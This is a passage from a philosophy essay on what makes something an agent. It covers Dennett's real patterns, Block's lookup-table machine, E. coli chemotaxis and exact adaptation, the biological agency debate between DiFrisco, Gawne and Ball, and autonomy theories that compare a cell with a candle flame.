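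Differences of degree can still be real, as with baldness. But many people will feel that a thermostat shouldn't be on the scale at all, and Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a reason. An ordinary thermostat closes its switch in response to one kind of change, by one mechanism, so one physical explanation covers every case. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. The goal unites these behaviours, but Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to all of them and absent from the animal's other behaviour.

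Bennett's condition separates the animal from the thermostat without referring to how clever the observer is. However, it makes the animal's status depend on its physiology. If biologists found that a single hunger circuit produced all the animal's food-seeking, the animal would fail the condition, and it seems odd that learning how hunger works could show that animals don't want food.

### Patterns in noisy pictures

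Everything so far depends on a real pattern in what the broker does. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say exactly what that means. He starts with six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, making five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls "bar code". The program also added random errors, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst, where no one can see any bars.

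Suppose you have to send someone an exact copy of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. A message like "bar code, except for these dots", followed by a list of the exceptions, may be shorter. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than listing it in full. For Dennett, a pattern is real if there is a shorter description, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

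Information theory tells us how much the list of exceptions costs. If each dot has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour, the best possible code needs, on average,

bits = 900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

The part in square brackets is the entropy, the average information we gain by learning whether one dot is an exception. For *p* = 0.01 it is 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808 bits per dot, or about 73 bits for the picture.

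| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50 per cent, knowing the rule gives you no information about any particular dot, and the pattern is gone. Stating the rule also takes a few bits, so the description is slightly longer than the plain list.

An observer can easily miss a pattern that is there. The obvious way to list exceptions is to give the position of each, which takes about ten bits per dot. At 1 per cent noise, listing nine dots takes roughly 90 bits, not much worse than the best code. At 25 per cent, listing 225 dots takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the full list, so someone who knew only this method would conclude that the picture was random. We would also probably miss the pattern by eye if someone converted the dots into a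 string of digits and letters, though a creature with different senses might see it at once.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on at the next step; otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, which has no hidden parts.

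Some groups of cells hold together. A "glider" is a group of five that travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters is much faster than applying the rule to every cell, but riskier, because stray debris can break these groups. Computer scientists have shown how to build a general-purpose computer from such parts. A computer that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, it would fill a screen three kilometres across.

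Such a computer could play chess. A viewer who didn't know this would see a faint glow of dots, but someone who worked out that it was playing chess could predict the next configuration by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

The saving here differs somewhat from the one in the bar code example. The rule of Life is already very short, so the chess description mostly saves calculation and the need to know the starting position. But the example shows that "it is trying to checkmate" can be informative even if the chess player is nothing more than the cells.

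The lectern's behaviour has a real pattern by Dennett's definition, since "it stays put" is shorter than a second-by-second record of its position. But "it *wants* to stay put" is no improvement on "it stays put". We could therefore ask whether treating something as rational gives a shorter or quicker description than the best one that leaves out beliefs and desires. The broker passes this test easily and the lectern fails it. The thermostat at best ties, because "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" is about as good as anything we could say about its wants. This comparison goes beyond what Dennett says, but it serves the purpose he intended for his remark about our predictive power, and a Martian could make it too.

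### How much is left to the observer

Two observers can still use different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations are slow, so he makes fewer bets. If both allow for their errors when they set the odds, both get rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how much time you have and how serious a mistake would be, but neither affects whether a pattern is there.

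Dennett then makes the bolder claim that when two ways of interpreting someone predict her behavior about equally well, there may be no further fact about which gives her real beliefs. Suppose Jones and Brown credit a woman called Ella with slightly different beliefs and desires. When their predictions differ, they are right about equally often, and neither can use the results to improve his scheme. Brown then predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett says, this needn't show that he understood her better, because Jones can treat his own failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

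The philosopher Donald Davidson accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, but he compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of stating one temperature. Dennett's claim is stronger because his two schemes give different predictions.

A third observer might beat them both at betting by trusting the schemes where they agree and giving even odds where they don't. This could be raised as an objection to Dennett, but the third observer doesn't credit Ella with any definite belief on the disputed points, which is roughly what he would recommend.

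A better objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. If he is right, there is a further fact, and a neuroscientist who knew enough could examine Ella's brain and settle the argument. Dennett treats Fodor's view as an open hypothesis, and in *True Believers* he even expects some loose version of it to prove correct. His claim that there is no further fact is therefore partly a prediction about how brains work.

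Even if he wins the bet, it doesn't follow that agency depends on a standpoint. Jones and Brown disagree about *what* Ella believes, but both treat her as a rational agent. Opposite verdicts on whether something is an agent could be equally correct only if treating it as rational and leaving rationality out worked equally well, as with the thermostat. Even in that case, Dennett would presumably say that both patterns are present, so neither observer has any reason to deny what the other sees.

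### A machine with the wrong insides

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagines a machine that gives sensible replies but has, he says, "the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers give it a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. They might write those replies by imagining what a particular person would say. The list is finite because the number of words is finite and only so many can be typed in an hour. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After your reply, it searches again using everything typed so far.

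Block is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, but his machine is also a problem for Dennett, because treating it as a talkative aunt would predict its replies very well. Unlike Heider and Simmel's triangles, the machine responds to what happens around it, since a different question would have got a different answer. Block would accept that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite unlike ours, and he rules out only machinery of this kind.

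An obvious reply is that no one could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how much the laws of physics would allow such a machine to store and transmit. It could keep a conversation going for only a few seconds, according to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

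Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity should be inconceivable, yet he has described one. Adding a rule that the machine must not rely on such a huge search would concede his point, since that rule concerns its internal workings. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different defence, that the machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not the process that produces it.

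Both sides can be partly right. Dennett can reasonably say that in our universe, anything that behaves sensibly for long must have rich internal machinery, so its behaviour is excellent evidence of intelligence. But Block is right that such evidence is different from intelligence itself.

The machine also reveals a gap in the idea of a real pattern. "Answer as Aunt Bertha would" is much shorter than the list, so the pattern in the replies is real, but the programmers put it there. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters came up with them. A rational pattern in what something does therefore doesn't show whose rationality it is, which matters a great deal if an agent is supposed to be the thing that acts. We can find out by looking at where the replies came from, but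 then we are no longer relying on the machine's behaviour alone.

### Is it only a useful fiction?

Critics have often called Dennett an instrumentalist about beliefs. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Some philosophers have attacked the comparison because they think centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others because they think centres of gravity are obviously real.

Dennett replies with another equally well-defined point, the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. No one has any use for that point, whereas centres of gravity help us represent real forces. Accuracy explains this usefulness, just as it explains why sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a chart of Maine than with a road map of Kansas. Similarly, people who predict each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires do much better than chance, while nobody has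 got rich by betting on astrology.

Beliefs also make a difference that we can test. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the sign's lettering affects the crowd much less than changing its meaning. Investigators test mechanisms in the same way.

Asked whether his view is realism or instrumentalism, Dennett fairly replies that the view is clearer than either label. But his standard for a real pattern is low. With a long enough code book, someone could read a game of chess into the grains of a sandpit. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system that way. The sandpit would fail because the code book would have to contain the game.

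Maraguat defends Dennett with a different argument, that patterns in physical behaviour are no more objective than patterns of purpose and intention. This is close to what Teller says about rocks, and neither argument establishes which things have intentions.

### Why observers agree

Almost everyone treats humans as agents and rocks as non-agents, which would be surprising if agency were purely subjective. *Yes, It’s Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* compares this agreement to the crab-like body, which needs explaining because it evolved separately in several lineages that aren't closely related. The essay accepts that agency is subjective in a sense, but suggests that people agree because they are recognising some structure in the world that is useful to know about for many different goals. A commenter on the essay doubts that agency is subjective even in that sense, since people once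 disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and that didn't make heat subjective.

A weakness of the comparison is that the crabs are striking because their lineages are separate, whereas human observers all belong to one species and have much the same visual system. Most viewers of Heider and Simmel's film agreed about the triangles' motives, although the triangles had none. People could therefore agree because they are alike, and not because of anything in what they observe. Agreement would be better evidence if observers with different senses and interests, such as Martians, picked out the same things.

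On Dennett's account of patterns, anyone who has to deal with stockbrokers, and can't effortlessly calculate what every particle will do, would save a great deal of work by treating them as rational. No one would save any work by treating a rock that way. Observers should therefore agree about whether something is an agent when the saving is large or zero, and disagree when it is small. This is roughly what happens, since people agree about stockbrokers and rocks but argue about thermostats and bacteria.

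## A swimming bacterium: whether a known mechanism leaves any agency to discover

Biologists can explain, almost molecule by molecule, how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food. If bacteria are agents because of how they are built, *E. coli* is one of the best places to look for evidence. If biologists can give the full explanation without using the word "agent", that is a reason to doubt that the word refers to anything in the cell.

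### How the cell finds food

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell can't steer, so it reaches food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving, which makes its runs in good directions last longer. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

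A short chain of proteins connects the food to the motors.

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. The receptors control CheA, a kinase, meaning an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. While the receptors are empty, CheA keeps attaching phosphate to itself and passing it on to a small messenger protein, CheY.
3. CheY carrying phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
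4. Attractant makes CheA less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

All this happens within a fraction of a second. But Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* points out that a chain like this has no obvious way to adapt. In a rich broth, CheA would stay switched off, and the cell would keep swimming in the same direction.

A slower process solves the problem. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. After a rise in attractant, methyl groups build up until CheA returns to its usual activity. The methyl groups act as a short memory because their number depends on the concentration a little earlier. The cell's tumbling depends on the difference between this record and what is bound to the receptors, which depends on the current concentration.

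### Exact adaptation

When the aspartate concentration around the cell changes and then holds steady, the tumbling rate returns almost exactly to its old value, whatever the new concentration. The lecture *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares this to integral feedback, in which a controller adds up the error over time and keeps correcting until none is left. Cruise control can use this method to hold a car's speed on a hill.

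A simple model shows how a cell could do the same. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *b* × *a*, where *a* is the fraction of receptors that are active. The number of methyl groups, *m*, then changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *b* × *a*

and stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*. The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in that result. With the made-up values *r* = 2 and *b* = 10, activity settles at 0.2. If a dose of aspartate pushes it down to 0.05, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of only 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 2, so they accumulate until activity is back at 0.2. A cell with twice as much CheR would settle at 0.4 and tumble more, but it would also return to 0.4 after every dose. (In the real cell, CheA also switches on CheB, so extra CheR raises activity by less than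 this.)

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested whether exact adaptation requires the cell to make just the right amount of each protein. In one set of experiments, they took cells that couldn't make their own CheR and added a controllable copy of the gene, which let them vary the amount of CheR from about half the normal level to about fifty times that level. They filmed the cells to measure how often they tumbled, added a large dose of aspartate, and waited for the tumbling to settle. Then they calculated the ratio of the tumbling rates before and after, which would be 1 if adaptation were exact. The steady tumbling rate and the time the cells took to adapt both changed a great deal with the amount of CheR, but the ratio stayed close to 1. This is what we would expect if exact adaptation comes from how the proteins are connected and not from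 precise amounts of them.

Nobody needed to mention the cell's wants to get this result. Treating the cell as rational also compares poorly with the best description that leaves out beliefs and desires. "It tumbles less when attractant is increasing" is about as short as "it wants food", and it also correctly predicts that the cell will swim towards useless chemicals that resemble food. The cell also does badly on Bennett's condition that a goal should unite behaviour with many different physical causes, because its receptors all work by changing the activity of CheA.

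The mechanism does contain something like a thermostat's setting, the value *r*/*b* to which activity returns. But this is a setting for how often the cell tumbles. A thermostat's setting is the temperature the householder wants, whereas nothing in this loop represents the goal of being near food.

### Four concepts of an agent

Okasha distinguishes real agents from things that merely act like agents, which separates two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some people mean it as a description that sets organisms apart from rocks, and also from organs and species. Others use it as an "as-if" tool for working out why a behaviour evolved. If someone had built a bacterium in a laboratory last week, the description would still be true of it, but the "as-if" approach would be no use because the bacterium's behaviour would have no evolutionary history to explain.

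Okasha also distinguishes four concepts of an agent, which give different results for *E. coli*.

| Concept | What it requires | Does *E. coli* qualify? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The immediate cause of the behaviour is inside the thing | Yes, and so does a beating heart | Neither, since it is too weak |
| Intelligent (from AI) | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | Yes, and so does a thermostat | Description |
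| Rational (from economics) | Its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising something | Unclear, because it may not make choices | "As-if" thinking |
| Intentional (from philosophy) | It acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions | No | "As-if" thinking |

Biologists can use the most demanding concepts in "as-if" thinking because they aren't claiming that the organism meets them. Okasha's example is a female rat that kills a malformed pup. A biologist may explain that she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it, without believing that the rat had any such thought. "As-if" thinking can also help with bacteria. *E. coli* is strongly attracted to some chemicals that do little for its growth. By asking what else a cell could want there, biologists can arrive at the hypothesis that it may be following the chemicals into new territory, and then test it.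 Bourrat and Barron count suggesting hypotheses among the advantages of explaining things by goals.

The AI sense of "agent" described *E. coli* as soon as anyone saw it respond to chemicals, whatever their standpoint. But it also describes a thermostat. Okasha thinks none of the four concepts captures the autonomy that seems to set organisms apart. A more informative concept of agency for bacteria would have to exclude thermostats without requiring thoughts.

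### Responding to what the surroundings offer

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, proposes such a concept. He thinks the debate has gone wrong because both sides assume that agency requires cognition, which means a bacterium has to be either a mere automaton or a thinker. He argues that it is neither, because it is too adaptive to be a mere automaton but can't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that a thinker can.

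Fulda defines agency as a capacity of the whole organism to respond to affordances. Affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, are what the surroundings offer a particular creature, for good or ill. A puddle offers a sparrow a drink but is a danger to an ant. Affordances are relational, as weight is, and the puddle is dangerous to the ant even when no observer is present. He also allows for degrees of agency, with single cells at the simple end.

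Fulda's claim that bacteria are too adaptive to be machines is hard to accept after Alon and colleagues' experiment, which traced a striking piece of adaptive behaviour to the way a few proteins are connected. Machines such as cruise control can also be adaptive. The science writer Philip Ball takes a similar line to Fulda in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), pointing out that no one can wholly predict chemotaxis from the stimuli alone. This is true, but the methyl groups account for part of the unpredictability. Two cells in the same concentration of aspartate will behave differently for a while if one has just arrived from a poorer spot. Chance also affects when a cell tumbles, but neither influence is evidence of a goal.

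Fulda's account explains mistakes better. CheA responds to a useless chemical that resembles food just as it responds to food, and the pathway is working normally when it does. We can call the response a mistake only by considering what the whole cell needs. A thermostat has no needs of its own, so only the householder suffers if the room gets too cold.

### Weighing several goals

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond argues that an organism causes its own behaviour only when its inherited goals leave open what it should do and it settles the matter itself. On this view, pursuing a goal isn't enough to make something an agent. A robot lawnmower pursues a goal, but its designers decided in advance what it would do. Natural selection can "pre-decide" an organism's behaviour in much the same way.

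His model is a judge choosing a sentence. She starts with no fixed outcome, weighs everything relevant to the case, and decides. If she followed a formula, such as reducing the sentence by a quarter when there are three mitigating facts, she would only be calculating, and whoever wrote the formula would have done the real deliberating.

Desmond applies this to a gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches. The gazelle has evolved to feel both hunger and fear, and at some distance from the lion they balance, so that neither determines what the gazelle does next. He compares this to symmetry breaking in physics. When hot iron cools below a certain temperature, the tiny magnets inside it line up within each region, although the laws of physics don't favour the direction they take.

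*E. coli* has conflicting goals too, in a sense. Aspartate, serine and several sugars attract it, leucine and some metal ions repel it, and oxygen can do either. When signals conflict, the bacteria sometimes pause, which Desmond takes as a sign that their goals are in balance. He doesn't conclude that *E. coli* is an agent, because that would require evidence that natural selection has not already fixed how a cell resolves the conflict.

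The mechanism gives some reason to doubt that the bacterium has agency. Since the receptors all affect CheA, opposite signals can partly cancel out, which looks like calculation in Desmond's terms. Natural selection can also settle how a cell will respond to a situation without any foresight of it, just as the designers of a pocket calculator don't have to foresee every sum.

Desmond argues mathematically that rules can't always cover an organism's behaviour. Computer scientists have proved that some problems of planning with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can find a good enough plan in every case. But an organism facing such a problem could still be following an imperfect rule. *E. coli* has very little information about where the food is, and the rule "tumble less when things improve" still works well enough.

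On Desmond's view, agency also seems to depend partly on what observers know. He thinks we should ask whether natural selection or the organism better explains a particular behaviour, given the evidence we have, and that it makes no sense to ask whether an organism is an agent in general. He says a rock that teeters on a cliff and falls to the left isn't deliberating, because Newton's laws determine its fall in advance.

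But this is weaker than the radical claim that a thing's status depends on a standpoint. Two biologists with different evidence could reasonably disagree about whether natural selection fixed a pausing cell's response, but one of them is wrong, because the answer is a fact about the history of the species.

### The case against agency in bacteria

DiFrisco and Gawne want to drop the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

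DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone can't show what an organism's goal is. Multicellular organisms tend to die whatever happens to them, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Goals therefore have to be connected to something other than the outcome, and DiFrisco and Gawne think that only mental representations, which some animals have, or a history of natural selection can provide the connection. Their example is antechinuses, small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, and the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to see whether the males that do it leave more offspring.

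They also argue that agency can't be tested as a cause. Researchers can block a signalling molecule to see how it affects wound healing, but they can't remove the animal's agency and leave everything else in place. And explaining healing by the body's goal of healing gives no way to predict when it will go wrong, as it does in tumours.

DiFrisco and Gawne's example of apparent choice is *E. coli*, which switches on the genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is available. They prefer to say that the cell has more than one stable state and that conditions determine which one it is in, rather than call the switch a decision. Some fluids heated from below, such as oil in a pan, also switch between stable patterns of flow, so they might count as agents too if switching were enough for agency.

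They also don't accept the argument that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually. Flight evolved gradually too, but it doesn't help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

### Ball's reply

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball answers that only some proponents of agency make the claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack. He agrees that such claims would need strong evidence. He thinks molecules, physiology and evolution produce agency, so it can't be a rival to explanations that mention them. He compares agency to photosynthesis. We could describe everything in a leaf by listing molecules that absorb light and pass on electrons, but no one thinks this shows that photosynthesis isn't real.

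Ball also thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne expect too much of natural selection. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but explaining how they see also requires optics. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't let us predict which way a hare will turn, or whether a well-fed fox will chase it. Ball calls adaptation "predictively barren" for this reason.

Ball is right that a thing still exists once we know its mechanism, and that natural selection leaves a lot unexplained. But DiFrisco and Gawne never rely on natural selection alone. They expect physiology to explain which way the hare turns, and Ball agrees that the turn has a physiological explanation. They also say that they are criticizing only one idea of agency. Where biologists treat agency as something to be explained, DiFrisco and Gawne object only that the word isn't essential.

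So the disagreement with Ball is mostly about whether the word "agency" is worth having. Photosynthesis sets a high standard for such a word, because we can measure the carbon dioxide a leaf takes in and the oxygen it gives off. There is no similar agreement about how to measure agency.

The word "chemotaxis" is a closer comparison. In *Bacillus subtilis*, the signalling works in the opposite way to that in *E. coli*. Attractants make CheA more active, and CheY carrying phosphate makes the cell run. Someone who knew only the molecules in *E. coli* would predict the wrong behaviour for *B. subtilis*, but would get it right if they knew that both species perform chemotaxis. The word is useful because it picks out what the two have in common without mentioning goals. Ball needs "agency" to do the same for a bacterium and a fox.

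One of his own examples shows how hard this is. He writes that phages, viruses that infect bacteria, pursue their prey just as the fox pursues the hare. But phages can't swim and mostly drift until they bump into a bacterium. DiFrisco and Gawne warn about how easy it is to see a chase where there isn't one.

Ball's argument about errors is stronger. Biologists routinely say that cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and he argues that there can be errors only if there are goals. Likewise, in chemotaxis, an inaccurate reset is a failure only if the cell is supposed to reset accurately. A critic can reply that natural selection supplies the standard for failure. A heart also fails when it stops pumping, but that doesn't make it an agent. Ball's argument therefore shows that cells and their parts have functions, which DiFrisco and Gawne can accept.

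Ball also has a good answer to the comparison with Heider and Simmel's film. He says viewers were right to detect agency and wrong only about where it was, because the people who made the film had planned the chase. Nobody planned the bacterium's movements, so any agency behind them must belong to the bacterium itself.

### The argument in 2026

In July 2026, Ball returned to the subject in Quanta Magazine and conceded that no proper theory of agency exists yet. He listed questions that such a theory would have to address, such as how organisms set their goals, whether anything in their molecules or nerves represents those goals, and how they combine information to reach a decision. The known mechanism of chemotaxis is already enough to answer some of these questions for that case. The cell combines information at CheA, and it doesn't seem to represent the goal anywhere.

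The people he interviewed mostly disagreed less than the published exchange suggests. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, said that her idea of agency involves neither conscious desire nor anything beyond physical processes, and she considers it a testable hypothesis. Kevin Mitchell doesn't want a definition that sorts things into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is all-or-nothing. He agreed that asking what the concept adds is "a really key question". His colleague Henry Potter thinks the way to make agency scientific is to find ways to measure its different dimensions.

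Okasha was more doubtful, saying that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond in different ways. If so, Sultan's hypothesis is true, but biologists already knew it. DiFrisco still held that no one can test whether an organism sets its own goals unless the organism can report what is in its mind.

### What would count as evidence

Under Potter's proposal, defenders of agency need a measure of it that is fixed in advance, doesn't depend on how the behaviour turns out, and applies to organisms with different mechanisms. For example, they could score species of bacteria by how many kinds of information affect their swimming, then test whether the score predicts how well each species copes with conditions its ancestors never met. The score would have to predict this better than knowledge of the species' pathways and usual habitat does. Ball suspects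 that organisms that seem to show more agency also have molecular pathways more open to context. This would be a good start if someone could measure apparent agency and openness to context separately.

To test Desmond's theory, researchers could put genetically identical cells in tiny channels between two competing attractants and record each cell's receptors, methyl groups and path. If one rule predicted what all the cells did, apart from some random variation, Desmond would have little reason to call them agents, because natural selection could have fixed that rule. The random variation wouldn't count either, since he says that random choices aren't agency. He needs behaviour that depends on each cell's circumstances, follows no inherited rule and isn't random, and it is hard to say what that would look like in a bacterium.

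DiFrisco and Gawne can't establish their view with a single experiment, because they deny that talk of agency will ever be useful. They can only show, case by case, that physiology and natural selection yield every correct prediction people make by talking about agency. They have done this fairly convincingly for the lactose switch, and the work on exact adaptation does much the same for chemotaxis. They accept that a psychological style of explanation could still help biology, and one clear success would count heavily against them.

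Biologists who treat bacteria as if they were agents, without claiming that they are, have much less to prove. Their approach is justified as long as it keeps suggesting hypotheses that pass ordinary tests, even if no bacterium is an agent.

Fulda's test is harder to meet because he requires talk of affordances to be explanatorily indispensable. It must explain something about bacteria that even a complete account of their molecules leaves out. The best candidate is the difference between food and a useless chemical that has the same effect on CheA. To use this difference, Fulda has to show that a cell has needs of its own in a sense that doesn't apply to a thermostat.

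## A living cell and a candle flame: self-maintenance as the mark of an agent

Autonomy theorists, such as Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Louis Virenque, think an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence, partly by controlling how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium that stops working falls apart, because its proteins decay, its membrane leaks, and nothing else will repair them, whereas a thermostat that stops working stays more or less as it was. These theorists think this difference is why a cell has needs of its own and a thermostat doesn't.

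But a candle flame keeps itself going too. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, giving off more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Like a cell, the flame takes in material, gives off waste and dies when its supplies run out. Autonomy theorists don't count it as an agent, so they have to say what the cell has that the flame lacks. They answer that the cell's parts produce and maintain one another, and that the cell regulates what passes between it and its environment.

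### Parts that maintain one another

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, spell out the first answer. They define a constraint as something that affects a process without being altered by it while the process lasts. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Over a longer period, enzymes decay and have to be replaced. One constraint depends on another when the other is needed to make or repair it.

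Imagine a very simple cell with three constraints:

- A, the ribosomes, maintain B by building new enzymes.
- B, the enzymes, maintain C by making fats for the membrane.
- C, the membrane, maintains A by holding in the materials for new ribosomes.

So A maintains B, B maintains C, and C maintains A. If any of them disappears, the other two eventually decay. Montévil and Mossio call this closure of constraints. Each constraint depends on another and helps to maintain another, and the set doesn't divide into two separate loops. This circularity isn't mysterious, because each step takes time. Today's membrane will help to produce later ribosomes, not the ones that build today's enzymes.

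A closed loop still needs an environment. Suppose a rock, D, shelters the cell from the current. D helps maintain the loop, but nothing in the loop maintains D. Suppose the enzymes also make a slime, E, that does nothing for the cell. D and E both interact with the loop but don't belong to it, so they are part of the cell's surroundings.

Montévil and Mossio contrast closure with the water cycle. Clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers, and rivers into sea and then clouds again, but no stage acts as a constraint on the production of the next. The ground and the sun shape the cycle, but the cycle doesn't maintain them. A flame looks similar, since wax turns into vapour and vapour into hot gas, and the flame doesn't make its wick. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) add that the parts of a self-maintaining system can have functions only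 if the system is differentiated, meaning roughly that different parts make different contributions.

### Three conditions

A system could maintain itself without doing anything we would call acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* therefore sets three conditions for agency and illustrates each with something that fails it.

An agent must be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container doesn't qualify, because only the container holds it together. An agent must also be an active source of its interaction with the environment, a condition called interactional asymmetry. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the active source of that interaction. Finally, the agent must regulate the interaction by norms of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any goal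 or standard that her body sets.

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The kitten isn't an agent when it is being warmed, though it may be one when it crawls towards its mother.

Barandiaran and colleagues found asymmetry the hardest condition to define. They couldn't simply require an agent to supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work either. Gravity dominates the fall of a diver as much as the fall of someone who slips off a cliff. What the diver does is change the conditions of her interaction with the world, by pushing off. They express this in three equations, where *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

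d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for some *p* in *Q*, during a limited time

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third is asymmetric because in it the system can change one of the conditions, *p*. For the diver, *p* includes whether there is ground under her feet.

Barandiaran and colleagues give a bacterium swimming towards food as their example of an agent. They don't discuss flames, but we can apply their conditions for agency to one.

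| Condition | Bacterium | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It builds and repairs its own membrane | Its burning and its fuel supply sustain each other, but it doesn't make its wick |
| Asymmetry | It changes how often it tumbles, and so what it meets next | It draws in air, but doesn't seem to adjust how it does so |
| Norms | It regulates its swimming in ways that help to keep it alive | It needs wax to last, but does nothing to get more when wax runs low |

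### Who draws the boundary

A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't all depend on an observer in this way. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane.

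They say that a cell's norms don't depend on an observer either. A cell can fail to hold itself together, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Sugar is good for the cell whether or not any biologist is interested in it. If this is right, the cell's boundary and needs don't depend on anyone else's mind, which is the kind of objectivity that matters here.

The regress argument shows only that some agents must have boundaries that no observer gave them, and those agents could all be people. To count bacteria as agents, the theory has to rely on closure.

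The argument about norms has a similar gap. A cell needs sugar to survive, but a flame also needs wax to keep burning, and nobody thinks that a flame *ought* to get wax. Autonomy theorists can't explain the difference just by pointing out that the cell would otherwise cease to exist. They have to add that the cell does something to prevent that.

### A candle with a loop

Excluding the flame by appealing to closure is harder than it seems. As Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle, the rising air cools the candle's outer edge, so the edge stays solid and forms a cup. The cup holds the melted wax that feeds the flame, and the flame drives the rising air. The air current, cup and flame therefore form a loop in which each maintains the next.

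An autonomy theorist could reply that the current and the flame are processes, not constraints, since air and wax flow through them and come out changed. But Montévil and Mossio face a similar problem with the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood, something a constraint shouldn't do. They answer that the constraint is the heart's architecture, which survives each beat, while the chemical energy in its cells gets used up. That answer is sensible, but someone could likewise say that the candle's constraint is the shape of the air current, which lasts while the air passes through it.

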